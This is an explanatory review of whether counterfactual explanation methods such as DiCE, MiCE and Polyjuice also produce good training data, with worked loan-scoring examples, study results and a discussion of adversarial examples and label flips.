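# Whether counterfactual explanations also make good training data

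## What counterfactuals are and their two uses

In machine learning, a counterfactual is a copy of an input, altered so that the outcome changes. For example, a classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort reviews into positive and negative) labels the film review "The film was boring" as negative. Replacing "boring" with "exciting" changes the label to positive. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* to show how a generator works, meaning any method or model that produces counterfactuals.

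Someone who wants to know why the classifier labelled the original review negative can look at the altered one. Changing only the word "boring" flipped the classifier's answer, so the decision depended on that word. A counterfactual used this way is called a counterfactual explanation. Someone training a classifier can also label the altered review "positive" and add it to the training data alongside the original. The two reviews have opposite labels but differ in only one word, so the classifier can't learn from the pair that "film" signals a negative review. Adding labelled counterfactuals to training data is called counterfactual augmentation.

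"Outcome" can mean either the model's prediction or the correct label. In a prediction flip, which many papers call validity, the model gives the altered input a different answer, while in a true-label flip the correct answer changes. The "exciting" example does both. Wang and colleagues also list "The film was barely boring" as a positive counterfactual. A classifier may well change its prediction for that sentence, but many readers would hesitate to call it positive. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes the extreme case, the adversarial example, in which the model's decision changes but the correct answer does not.

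### Searching for one counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard recipe for explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. For example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant doesn't learn how the model works, and doesn't need to. The explanation concerns only the model's beliefs, which, Wachter and colleagues write, "need not reflect reality".

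Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. Wachter and colleagues turn this around: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the target output, say 1 for "loan granted". The first term is the squared gap between the model's output and the target. The second term, d, is the distance between the original and altered inputs. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. Hasan and Talbert (2021) describe the effects of extreme values in *Counterfactual Examples for Data Augmentation*. A very high λ leads to the input whose output is closest to the target, however far that input is from the original. A low λ leads to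 inputs that closely resemble the original, even if the prediction hardly changes.

Suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.2. Each extra unit of income adds 0.1 to the score and 1 to the distance, and the target score is 1. The loss is then lowest at 8 − 50/λ extra units, or at zero where that number is negative. With λ at 5, the search leaves income unchanged, because any increase would add more distance than it would remove in weighted prediction error. With λ at 10, it adds 3 units and reaches a score of 0.5, and with λ at 50, it adds 7 and reaches 0.9. The score never reaches 1, so Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, and stop once the prediction is close enough to the target. Hasan and Talbert write "close enough" as a tolerance ε, with |f(x′) − y′| ≤ ε.

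The choice of d strongly affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between its values in the data and the middle value, and then adding up the results. A £1,000 change in income then counts for little if incomes vary widely. Sums of absolute changes also tend to produce solutions that leave most features unchanged, and a person can understand a change in income alone more easily than small changes to a dozen features. When they instead used a plain squared distance on data about law students, the search proposed a student with a race value of 0.3, although the data coded race only as 0 or 1.

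Text needs a different kind of search because words can't be changed gradually, and there is no value halfway between "boring" and "exciting". Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, train a second model, an editor, to fill blanks in a text so that the result fits a given label. Their method then blanks out the words that most influence the classifier and has the editor fill them in to fit the opposite label. It uses binary search to look for the smallest share of the text that needs replacing, and stops at the first edit that flips the prediction.

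### Searching for several at once

One counterfactual may be of no use to the person who gets it. The applicant who can't earn more might still be able to ask for a smaller loan or finish a degree. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of k counterfactuals, c₁ to cₖ, in one go. Their method, DiCE, minimises

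(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the earlier objective, but they are averaged over the set, and y is now the desired outcome. Mothilal and colleagues replace the squared gap with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z·logit(f(c))), where the logit is the model's raw score and z is 1 or −1 depending on the desired class. A squared gap keeps pulling the prediction towards 1 after it has crossed the 0.5 threshold, which changes the input more than necessary to make the prediction more certain. The hinge loss drops to zero once the raw score reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73.

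The last term rewards diversity, or how much the counterfactuals in the set differ from one another. K is a table with one row and one column per counterfactual, and each entry is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). The entry is 1 for identical counterfactuals and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a set of two, the determinant of this table is 1 − s², where s is the entry for the pair. The determinant is 0 if the two are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and about 0.94 at a distance of 3, so most of the reward comes from the first unit of distance. In larger sets, a single exact duplicate makes the determinant 0. The minus sign lets the search increase diversity by minimising the term.

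Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a range of values. The objective doesn't include the number of changed features, because gradient descent works poorly with counts. Instead, after generating the counterfactuals, DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the prediction stays flipped. Choosing the weights involves trade-offs. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) describes a later generator with its own adjustable weights. Lowering its weight on closeness consistently gave more varied counterfactuals, but they were also further from the original, changed more features and looked less like real data.

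### What augmentation is for

The simplest reason to add counterfactuals to training data is a shortage of data. Hasan and Talbert simulate a shortage by keeping a fifth of a census dataset and adding counterfactuals generated with DiCE. They deliberately don't address a related purpose, which is to add examples of a rare class. If one borrower in fifty defaults, the training data contains few defaulters, and counterfactuals made from the borrowers who don't default could supply more.

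A more ambitious aim is to stop a model from relying on spurious features, which go with the label in the training data but do not determine it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that simple classifiers trained on film reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. They paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,500 reviews to fit the opposite label, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers had no reason to remove "horror", so it also appeared in reviews with the opposite label. If 80 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative, rewriting all 100 and keeping the word gives 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, so "horror" no longer predicts the label. When Kaushik and colleagues combined the original and rewritten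 reviews, these words stopped predicting sentiment.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies the same arithmetic but uses a language model instead of crowd workers. The task is natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The method finds the two-word phrases most strongly associated with one label. When one sentence in a pair contains such a phrase, the language model rewrites the other sentence so that the label changes but the phrase stays.

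### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually judge augmentation by the model's accuracy after training, which depends heavily on the choice of test. An ordinary test uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, so a spurious feature that helped in training also helps in the test. Contrast tests remove that help. Gardner and colleagues have experts make small changes to test inputs so that the correct answer changes, and they count a model as consistent only if it gets every version in the group right. Models did up to 25% worse on these sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that although a failure exposes a fault, a pass doesn't prove that the model has none.

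An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source or population than the training data. Kaushik and colleagues ran all three kinds of test. Their results for a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, show why a single test score is not enough.

| Training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
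| 1,700 originals and 1,700 rewrites | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |

Both rows use the same amount of data, so quantity can't explain the difference. Augmentation slightly hurt performance on the ordinary test. It produced a very large gain on rewritten reviews, but the same pool of workers wrote the training and test rewrites, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with their habits. The 2.4-point gain in the Amazon column is more informative.

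Researchers don't always distinguish between the categories. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) treats human-written counterfactuals as out-of-distribution data. Augmentation generally improved a topic classifier's performance on them in every language tested. For natural language inference, augmentation hurt performance in English, while training on counterfactuals in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

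Explanations have their own set of scores. The flip rate is the share of generated counterfactuals that achieve the intended flip. For explanations, flips are normally judged by the model being explained, but Wang and colleagues found text studies that used human annotators, a separate classifier or a vote among several classifiers, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was judged. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original. Sparsity is how few features or words changed. Plausibility is how likely the counterfactual is to occur in the real data, and *CEL* (2026), a benchmark for explanation methods, estimates it with a separate model of the data distribution. For text, Ross and colleagues compare how well a language model predicts the words before and after the edit, with a ratio of 1 as the ideal. On film reviews, their method reached a flip rate of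 100%, changed about 17% of the words and scored 0.98 on that ratio.

Mothilal and colleagues also wanted to score how well counterfactuals help a person understand a model, and they used a very simple classifier in place of the person. They trained it on only the original input and its counterfactuals, then checked how often its predictions matched the real model's on 1,000 random points nearby. This measures how useful an explanation is as training data, although the "correct" answers are the model's own predictions.

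In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, then compared the ratings with seven automatic scores. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining more scores did not reliably predict the ratings any better. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could have missed modest correlations, but it had a good chance of detecting a strong one. A pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found slightly better agreement with the standard measures. People picked the option that scored better on proximity in about 63% of cases and the one that scored better on sparsity in about 69%.

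### One method for both?

Some researchers already use one generator for both purposes. *Macro* (2026) describes a generator that produces explanations in many languages, which are then added to the training data with the labels the model itself predicts. Accuracy rose on both datasets, while counterfactuals from a competing generator lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. There are three main views on whether a method that makes good explanations can also be expected to make good training data. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, hold that one general-purpose generator can serve both uses, as long as people select from its output separately for each. Others hold that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other, because an explanation has to flip the model's prediction while a training example has to carry the correct answer. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) takes a third approach,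 generating counterfactuals while the model is still learning and comparing them with real members of the target class so that the finished model yields plausible explanations.

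## The case for one method serving both uses

Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and would accept an otherwise identical one who earns £45,000. If the model has a single income cut-off for such applicants, the cut-off lies somewhere in that £15,000 range. Had the accepted applicant earned £31,000, the range would be only £1,000. A rejected applicant can use such pairs to learn how the model decides, and a learning algorithm can use them to find the line between good and bad loans.

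People who favour one method for both uses start from this similarity. Only the differences between two inputs can explain their different outcomes, so the fewer differences there are, the easier it is to find the ones that matter. If the two applicants also differed in age, debts and occupation, neither a person nor an algorithm could tell which difference mattered. Both also benefit from realistic examples. A person learns little from a classifier's answer to a string of nonsense, and an algorithm trained on nonsense learns from inputs it will never receive in use. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who observed that people prefer imagined alternatives that stay close to what happened and could easily have come about. A generator of close, fluent and realistic examples on the other side of a boundary should therefore help both people and algorithms,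 they argue, and building a separate one for each would waste effort.

### Letting a classifier stand in for the reader

Mothilal and colleagues came close to testing this argument when they used a simple classifier to stand in for a person reading DiCE's explanations. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives any new input the label of the most similar example it has stored, and here it had only the original input and at most ten counterfactuals. It had to match the real model's answers at random points within 0.5, 1 or 2 median absolute deviations of the original on the numerical features. They compared it with LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour around one input, and gave LIME 5,000 samples.

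On census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, four counterfactuals gave an F1 score of 0.44 at the smallest radius, against 0.19 for LIME. F1 combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the classifier finds, with 1 as a perfect score. DiCE beat LIME in most configurations, with some exceptions on loan data. Scores rose so quickly with the first few counterfactuals that Mothilal and colleagues thought two might be enough. Except on the loan data, simpler methods with no diversity term scored about the same as DiCE, so diversity made little difference here.

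A handful of explanations therefore served as a small training set, which is some evidence that counterfactuals could be reused for training. But the classifier was only imitating the model. The loan model was right on only about two-thirds of its test cases, and a classifier that imitated it perfectly would get the other third wrong too. Mothilal and colleagues also didn't add the counterfactuals to the original training data and retrain the model.

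The classifier may not resemble a human reader, either. With one example on each side, it draws its line halfway between them. Given a rejection at £30,000 and an acceptance at £45,000, it predicts that £38,000 would be enough. A person who knows that £45,000 is roughly the lowest successful income would predict a rejection. Mothilal and colleagues describe the classifier as a best case for how a user might extrapolate, but in this example it does worse than an attentive reader. They left testing with real people to future work.

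### Polyjuice: one pool for every use

Wu and colleagues built their generator, Polyjuice, on the explicit claim that counterfactuals can be generated without first deciding how they will be used. Earlier generators required a particular relationship between the original and the altered text, such as a prediction flip, and excluded everything else, including some informative examples. If someone changes "It is great for kids" to "It is great for no one" and a sentiment classifier still labels it positive, the classifier has a fault, but a search for prediction flips would never return that sentence.

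Polyjuice instead produces a general pool of altered sentences without consulting any classifier, and a separate step selects from the pool for each use. Wu and colleagues call everything in the pool a counterfactual, but many don't change any outcome, so "variants" is a clearer word.

The generator is GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with further training on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Some pairs came from the rewritten reviews of Kaushik and colleagues and the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, others from collections of paraphrases. A user supplies a sentence and can add one of eight control codes, which specify the kind of change:

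- *negation* adds or removes a "not" or something similar
- *quantifier* changes an amount, as in "a dog" to "three dogs"
- *lexical* swaps one word or noun phrase, as in "embraced" to "attacked"
- *resemantic* replaces a short phrase
- *insert* adds a short phrase
- *delete* removes one
- *restructure* changes the grammar, for example from passive to active
- *shuffle* moves or swaps parts of the sentence

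The user can also mark blanks where the change should go. Without these instructions, Polyjuice chooses the code and the location itself. The negation code raised the share of successful attempts from 5% to 47%, while the quantifier code raised it only from 50% to 56%.

Some combinations of codes and blanks produce nonsense, so a filter compares how probable the original GPT-2 finds each sentence before and after the edit. It discards a variant if the log-probability falls by more than 10 points. This is lenient, since if the logarithms are natural, a variant can be up to 22,000 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass. Crowd workers still judged that 76% to 86% of the variants, depending on the task, were probably written by a native speaker. Wu and colleagues suggest a stricter filter when no person checks the output, but warn that it would also remove surprising edits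 that are fluent.

### Selecting for training

To select varied examples for training, an algorithm describes each variant by its changed words, control code and grammatical structure, then repeatedly picks the one least like those it has already picked. This way, crowd workers don't have to label the same change, such as "black" to "white", over and over. They see the original, its label and three variants, and they label each variant or reject it as not fluent.

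Between 40% and 63% of the variants, depending on the task, kept the original's label. Wu and colleagues removed these to make a contrast test. The best available models scored 9 to 19 points lower on it than on the originals, a drop similar to those on tests that experts had written by hand. For sentiment training, they kept the same-label variants and drew at random from all the variants of each original that had at least one variant with a different label.

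They then trained RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, on 4,000 original sentences and 2,000 variants. The comparison model got 6,000 originals, so any gain had to come from the kind of data, not the amount.

| Test data | 6,000 originals | 4,000 originals and 2,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (same source as training) | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| Senti140 (tweets) | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 84.8% | 86.4% |
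| Amazon book reviews | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| IMDb contrast set | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| IMDB-CAD (rewritten reviews) | 86.5% | 89.7% |

Augmentation didn't help on the ordinary test, and the differences on the three sets of unaltered reviews are no larger than the variation between training runs. It did help on tweets, which look least like the training data, and on reviews with small edits that change the correct answer. The 3.2-point gain on IMDB-CAD should be discounted somewhat, because those reviews come from Kaushik and colleagues, and Polyjuice was trained on about 1,700 of their rewritten reviews. Its variants may therefore reflect the habits of the people who wrote the test. The 1.8-point gain on the contrast set is less affected by this problem, because Wu and colleagues kept that set's film reviews out of Polyjuice's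 training. They also found that accuracy on the Amazon reviews fell when variants made up a large share of the training data.

In a pilot study on the other two tasks, natural language inference and duplicate question detection, randomly chosen variants seemed no better than the same amount of extra ordinary data. Wu and colleagues suspect that Polyjuice lacks the task-specific information needed to find the edits that matter, so they directed it to patterns of interest, such as prepositions. For example, given "His surfboard is beneath him" with "beneath" blanked out, Polyjuice produced "His surfboard is next to him".

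A model trained on 20,000 original examples and 1,574 of these targeted Polyjuice variants scored 57.7% on one difficult inference test, compared with 54.5% for the same amount of ordinary data and 55.8% when the variants were replaced by the same number of handwritten counterfactuals. On the seven other tests, the handwritten counterfactuals did slightly better on five, and the Polyjuice variants did about a point better on two. For duplicate questions, accuracy on a deliberately tricky test rose from 37.0% to only 38.7%.

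### Selecting for explanation

For explanation, the selection step starts with SHAP, a method that masks words to estimate how much each one contributed to a prediction. The algorithm then selects surprising variants, meaning those that contradict SHAP's estimates.

In one example, a model predicts with 98.2% confidence that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" are duplicates. Changing "friend" to "woman" in the second question flips the prediction, even though SHAP gives "friend" a low weight. Replacing "in depression", which has a high SHAP weight, with "suicidal" leaves the prediction unchanged.

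To find such cases, Wu and colleagues compute an observed importance for each word t:

D(t) = [s(t) + Σ w · |f(x) − f(x̂)|] / (n + 1)

Here s(t) is the word's SHAP weight and n is the number of variants x̂ that change the word. The difference |f(x) − f(x̂)| is how far the model's predicted probability moves, and w is 1 divided by the number of words the variant changes, so a variant that changes two words counts half as much for each. Suppose "friend" has a SHAP weight of 0.05, and three one-word edits to it move the probability by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its observed importance is then 2.45/4, or about 0.61, which is 0.56 above its SHAP weight, so SHAP has underrated the word. Including s(t) in the sum keeps a single unusual variant from dominating. The algorithm, which doesn't need the true label, finds the most underrated and most overrated words and shows the most extreme variant for each.

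To test the selection, Wu and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students who had experience explaining models. The students saw an example, the model's prediction and the SHAP weights, and could try up to ten edits of their own. They then predicted the model's answer for six new variants. They were wrong on 45% of the variants that the algorithm had chosen for surprise, only slightly better than guessing. Two other graduate students wrote surprising variants by hand. They took between an hour and a half and two hours to do this for 20 originals, and their sentences were less often fluent than the algorithm's.

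The error rate shows that the participants lacked information that the variants contained. The study didn't test whether seeing that information would have improved their understanding of the model. The study's design also caused some of the error, because the participants had just read the SHAP weights and the algorithm chose variants that contradict those weights.

### What separate selection concedes

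The two selection steps have almost nothing in common. Selection for training uses people's labels and ignores the predictions of the model that will learn from the data, while selection for explanation uses one model's predictions and ignores the correct answers. If the same example informed a person and a learner equally well, one selection would be enough for both. Wu and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the surprising variants to see whether they would also make good training data. Their results support sharing a generator, which is a weaker claim than the one about boundaries at the start of this argument. Even the generation step wasn't entirely shared, since the inference and duplicate-question tasks needed blanks in chosen places.

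*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for text, classes Polyjuice as primarily a generator of datasets, whose output becomes an explanation only through filtering. It recommends caution when the same method is supposed to make models more robust and to explain them. A filter can only select from the edits Polyjuice has already generated, which may not include the smallest edit that flips a particular classifier. The MiCE method of Ross and colleagues instead uses the classifier to search for that edit.

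Another group's test gives this objection some support. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), Polyjuice flipped 96.86% of predictions on IMDb film reviews, but its average edit distance was 0.884, where 0 means identical, which is close to writing a new review. A method using the language model GPT-4 flipped 97.2% with a distance of 0.142. Polyjuice may have changed the reviews so much partly because it was trained on sequences of at most 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), and film reviews are often longer. Its distance was 0.367 on the much shorter inference sentences.

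### Is selection the cheap part?

Defenders of a shared generator can accept that the requirements differ and reply that this matters little, because selecting edits is easy and generating them is hard. Writing good edits takes time, and people overlook some of them. In *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, Wu (2022) gives the example of experts who want to teach a model about negation and change "is great" to "is not great" but don't think of "could have been great". Labelling is also quicker than writing. Workers took a median of 10 seconds to label a Polyjuice variant, or about 36 seconds per inference variant once Wu and colleagues had thrown out unreliable workers and clumsy sentences. Kaushik and colleagues reported about two minutes to write one. This comparison is the basis for the claim that Polyjuice needs around 70% less human effort.

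Researchers still build systems this way. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a generator whose candidates must meet minimum scores for flipping the label, fluency and similarity to the original. Those that pass are ranked by a weighted score and used both to test sentiment models and to improve them. For tabular data, *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses a similar final step for explanation alone, picking candidates from a pool one at a time to maximise closeness and diversity. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) generate counterfactuals to flip a model's predictions, then reuse them as training data.

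Generators can be interchangeable too. *CORE* (2022) presents one that retrieves relevant text and then edits it. This generator had not been trained to write counterfactuals for SST-2, the training source in the sentiment experiment above. Its data were still about as useful as Polyjuice's on out-of-distribution tests, in the same design of 4,000 original examples and 2,000 additions.

Choosing counterfactuals for training can take more than checking that the label has flipped. *CoCoGEC* (2026), which deals with correcting grammar, still has a large pool of valid counterfactuals after that check, and uses a further score to pick out the near-misses that would be hardest for a model. A sentence that only gains the word "generally" ranks high, while one with a new subject, "Consumer products", ranks low. But a computer calculates the score, so the extra step takes little human labour.

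The need for human labels is harder to dismiss. Polyjuice doesn't aim for any particular label, so, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out, people still have to label what it produces. Each labelled variant takes 36 seconds, whether or not its label has flipped. If a project needs only flipped ones, and 40% to 63% of the variants don't qualify, each usable example takes between 60 and 97 seconds at that rate. The saving over two minutes of writing shrinks from 70% to between 19% and 50%. The true saving is probably a little larger, because the two minutes don't include quality checks. Wu and colleagues would add that variants with unchanged labels are useful too, as in their sentiment experiment.

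In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) used Polyjuice and two other language models, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, to alter sexist and hateful posts, then gave every altered post the opposite label without checking it. They knew that Polyjuice often leaves the label unchanged and wanted a conservative estimate of what full automation could achieve. Classifiers trained on the Polyjuice data did poorly on out-of-distribution tests. Two of the researchers read a sample of 600 altered posts and found that the original label still applied to 57% of those on sexism and 70% of those on hate speech. One Polyjuice rewrite labelled non-sexist was "I do not like female managers teachers". ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%, which implies that about four in five of the posts from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 had gone into training with the wrong label.

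## The case that the two uses need different labels

Using one method for both purposes can put mislabeled examples in the training data, as happened with sexist posts labeled "non-sexist." An explanation has to flip the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right, because it describes the model, while a training example describes the world and needs the correct label whatever any model predicts. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* draws the same distinction. A search for prediction flips may also find examples whose true label flips, but it doesn't guarantee them.

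### One applicant, two changes

Suppose people repay a loan whenever their score, which is their income minus their debt in thousands of pounds, is at least 20. A lender's model calculates the same score and approves anyone with 20 or more, except that it wrongly adds 6 for people who live in postcode A. An applicant outside postcode A has an income of 40 and a debt of 25. The true score and the model's score are both 15, so the model correctly rejects the application.

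Raising the applicant's income by 5 brings both the true score and the model's score to 20, which flips the true label and the prediction. Moving the applicant to postcode A raises the model's score to 21 but leaves the true score at 15, so only the prediction flips.

The change of address is the more revealing explanation. It shows the applicant, or anyone checking the model for unfairness, that the model's answer changes with the address even when the finances stay the same. They learn little from the income rise that they wouldn't have guessed.

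The moved applicant's record can help or harm as a training example, depending on its label. If someone labels it "repaid", as the model would, it has the opposite label from the original record but differs otherwise only in postcode. A new model that adds a bonus b for postcode A can fit both records only if b is at least 5, so it learns the fault. If the label is "not repaid", 15 + b must stay below 20, so b must be less than 5, which reduces the fault but doesn't remove it. An applicant with a true score of 19, moved to postcode A and labelled correctly, would force b below 1.

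The two flips can combine in four ways. In the table, the model is right about every original.

| Change | What flips | As an explanation | As a training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 40 to 45 | Both | Accurate but unsurprising | Useful to a new model, though this one already gets it right |
| Applicant moves to postcode A | Prediction only | Exposes the fault | Teaches the fault if labelled "repaid", corrects it if labelled "not repaid" |
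| Someone in postcode A with an income of 40 goes from a debt of 18 to 23 | True label only | Doesn't count as one, but shows a change the model should react to | Corrects the fault if labelled "not repaid" |
| Income rises from 40 to 42 | Neither | Shows that a small rise isn't enough | Adds little here |

A search for prediction flips never returns the change in debt, although a model could learn a lot from it. It returns the move, which is valuable for both uses, but with the wrong label. The argument therefore implies that explanations can be useful as training data if someone relabels them, though some of the best training examples will be missing.

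### Why the nearest flip is often a mistake

The search for an explanation finds the nearest input that flips the model's prediction, so it favours places where the model's boundary is too close to the original. Explanations may therefore land on the model's errors more often than they would if those errors were spread evenly.

Suppose ten different changes to an input would each flip the true label at a distance of 5, and the model's boundary for each change is independently and equally likely to lie at 4 or 6. The model errs equally often in both directions, but the nearest prediction flip is at 4, where the true label hasn't changed, unless all ten boundaries lie at 6. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024. An image has thousands of pixels to alter, so a search for the nearest counterfactual has many more chances to find a change that flips the prediction but not the true label.

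The choice of distance can also determine whether the same model and applicant produce a good training example or a harmful one. Wachter and colleagues divide each numerical change by the feature's median absolute deviation. If a changed category counts as 1, the applicant's move has a distance of 1. If the median absolute deviation of income is 10, the applicant's income rise has a distance of 0.5, so the search picks the income rise. If it is 4, the income rise has a distance of 1.25, so the search picks the move.

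### Does a more accurate model close the gap?

If a model were right about every possible input, the two uses would need the same labels. Making a fault smaller also helps. If the bonus were 1 instead of 6, the applicant would score only 16 after moving and would still be rejected.

In the example with ten changes, however, a better model might have boundaries at 4.9 and 5.1 instead of 4 and 6. The nearest flip would still fall short of the true boundary in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, but only by 0.1, so a slightly larger change would also flip the true label. For numerical features, better models can therefore make the errors smaller without making them less frequent.

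Test accuracy can also hide a large fault, because it covers only the kinds of input that appear in the test data. Suppose 2% of applicants live in postcode A, and a tenth of those have true scores between 14 and 20, where the bonus changes the decision. The lender's model then misjudges 0.2% of applicants, so its accuracy is 99.8%. Yet every rejected applicant elsewhere with a score of at least 14 can get approved by moving to postcode A.

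High accuracy on the training data can even be a bad sign, because the model may have overfitted, learning quirks of that data that don't hold elsewhere. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability through Explainability*, report that the more a model overfits, the easier it is to find a small change to an input that flips the prediction. They draw a small ball around each training example and estimate, by random sampling, how much of it lies on the other side of the model's boundary. They argue that a boundary that bends around every training example passes close to most of them. They deliberately ignore whether the flips are realistic, and they don't measure how often the true label flips too.

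*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, although it concerns changes to the true label that a model misses. It tested two language models that answer questions from a passage, T5-Large and the larger Qwen2.5-7B. In some passages, the answer was replaced with another of the same type, such as one date with another, so that the correct answer changed. Qwen2.5 gave more exact answers than T5 on all five question sets with the original passages, but on only one with the edited passages. The largest difference was on trivia questions.

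| Trivia questions answered exactly | Original passages | Edited passages |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 67.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 31.5% |

Qwen2.5 had probably memorized many of the original answers and gave them despite the edit. On the other four sets, the two models scored within two points of each other on the edited passages, so greater accuracy didn't generally hurt much, but it didn't reliably help either.

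### Adversarial examples and "wrong" labels

The move to postcode A fits the definition of an adversarial example because the prediction flips while the correct answer stays the same. Giorgi and colleagues note that the two kinds of search are closely related but have different aims. An attacker wants the model to fail, while someone seeking an explanation wants to understand it.

Researchers have considered using adversarial examples as training data since at least 2013. That year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others trained on entirely separate data, and suggested that training on them might improve generalisation. The usual method keeps each image's original, correct label, which is like labelling the moved applicant "not repaid". But most defences of this kind reduce accuracy on ordinary images, according to the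 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020).

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered images so that a model assigned them to the wrong class, then used that wrong class as the label. For example, a picture that anyone would recognise as a cat might be labelled a dog. A new model trained only on such images could still classify ordinary ones. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the new model as generalising well, while later work more cautiously reports "non-trivial performance".

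Ilyas and colleagues use non-robust features to explain why the wrong labels didn't simply teach wrong lessons. These features are patterns that predict the class well but are brittle and make no sense to people. On this account, the altered cat picture contains a faint pattern associated with dogs in the data, so a model can learn something correct from the label "dog" even though the picture shows a cat.

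This is a serious objection to the claim that a model's mistaken labels are worthless for training, but it doesn't show that they help with the main purpose of augmentation. Suppose residents of postcode A usually repay because they tend to have high incomes. A model trained on moved applicants labelled "repaid" could do fairly well on new applicants from the same population. It would do badly if poorer people moved into the area, which is the kind of failure augmentation is supposed to prevent. The new model was also trained only on adversarial images, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of adding them to correctly labelled data.

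*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rival explanation that needs no hidden patterns. In a simple example, all ordinary images lie on a flat sheet at height 0, and the model classifies anything above its boundary as a cat and anything below it as guacamole. The boundary stays close to the sheet, dipping to −1 beneath each cat image and rising to +1 above each guacamole image. An attacker fools the model by moving cat images down to −2 and guacamole images up to +2, across the boundary.

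A new model learns that the images at −2 are guacamole and those at +2 are cats. If its boundary also keeps a distance of 1 from its training images, it runs at −1 beneath the original cats and at +1 above the original guacamole. The old boundary ran in the same places, so the new model classifies the original images correctly. In this picture, the "wrong" labels work because they let the new model reconstruct the old one.

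Both explanations may hold, for different images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial images that use real features of the data from those that exploit bugs. Images that use real features should still be useful for training when they carry the "wrong" label, and should keep fooling the model after random transformations. A flipped prediction alone isn't enough to tell which kind an image is.

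### What happens when the model supplies the labels

For text, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* gives a reason not to judge training data by how often it flips predictions. Counterfactuals written by language models flipped 73% to 92% of predictions in topic classification, depending on the language and the model, but only 34% to 51% in natural language inference. Yet when training used all six languages, the inference counterfactuals improved accuracy in most of them, while the topic counterfactuals gave reliable gains only in English and Spanish. In Swahili, topic accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points. The study attributes the topic results to counterfactuals that often flipped the prediction without changing the text enough to flip the true label.

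The topic scores differ by multiples of 1.01 points, which implies that the test had only 99 sentences, so small differences mean little. The topic counterfactuals also generally helped on the human-written tests described earlier. Label noise is a plausible cause of the poor results, but the study doesn't isolate its effect.

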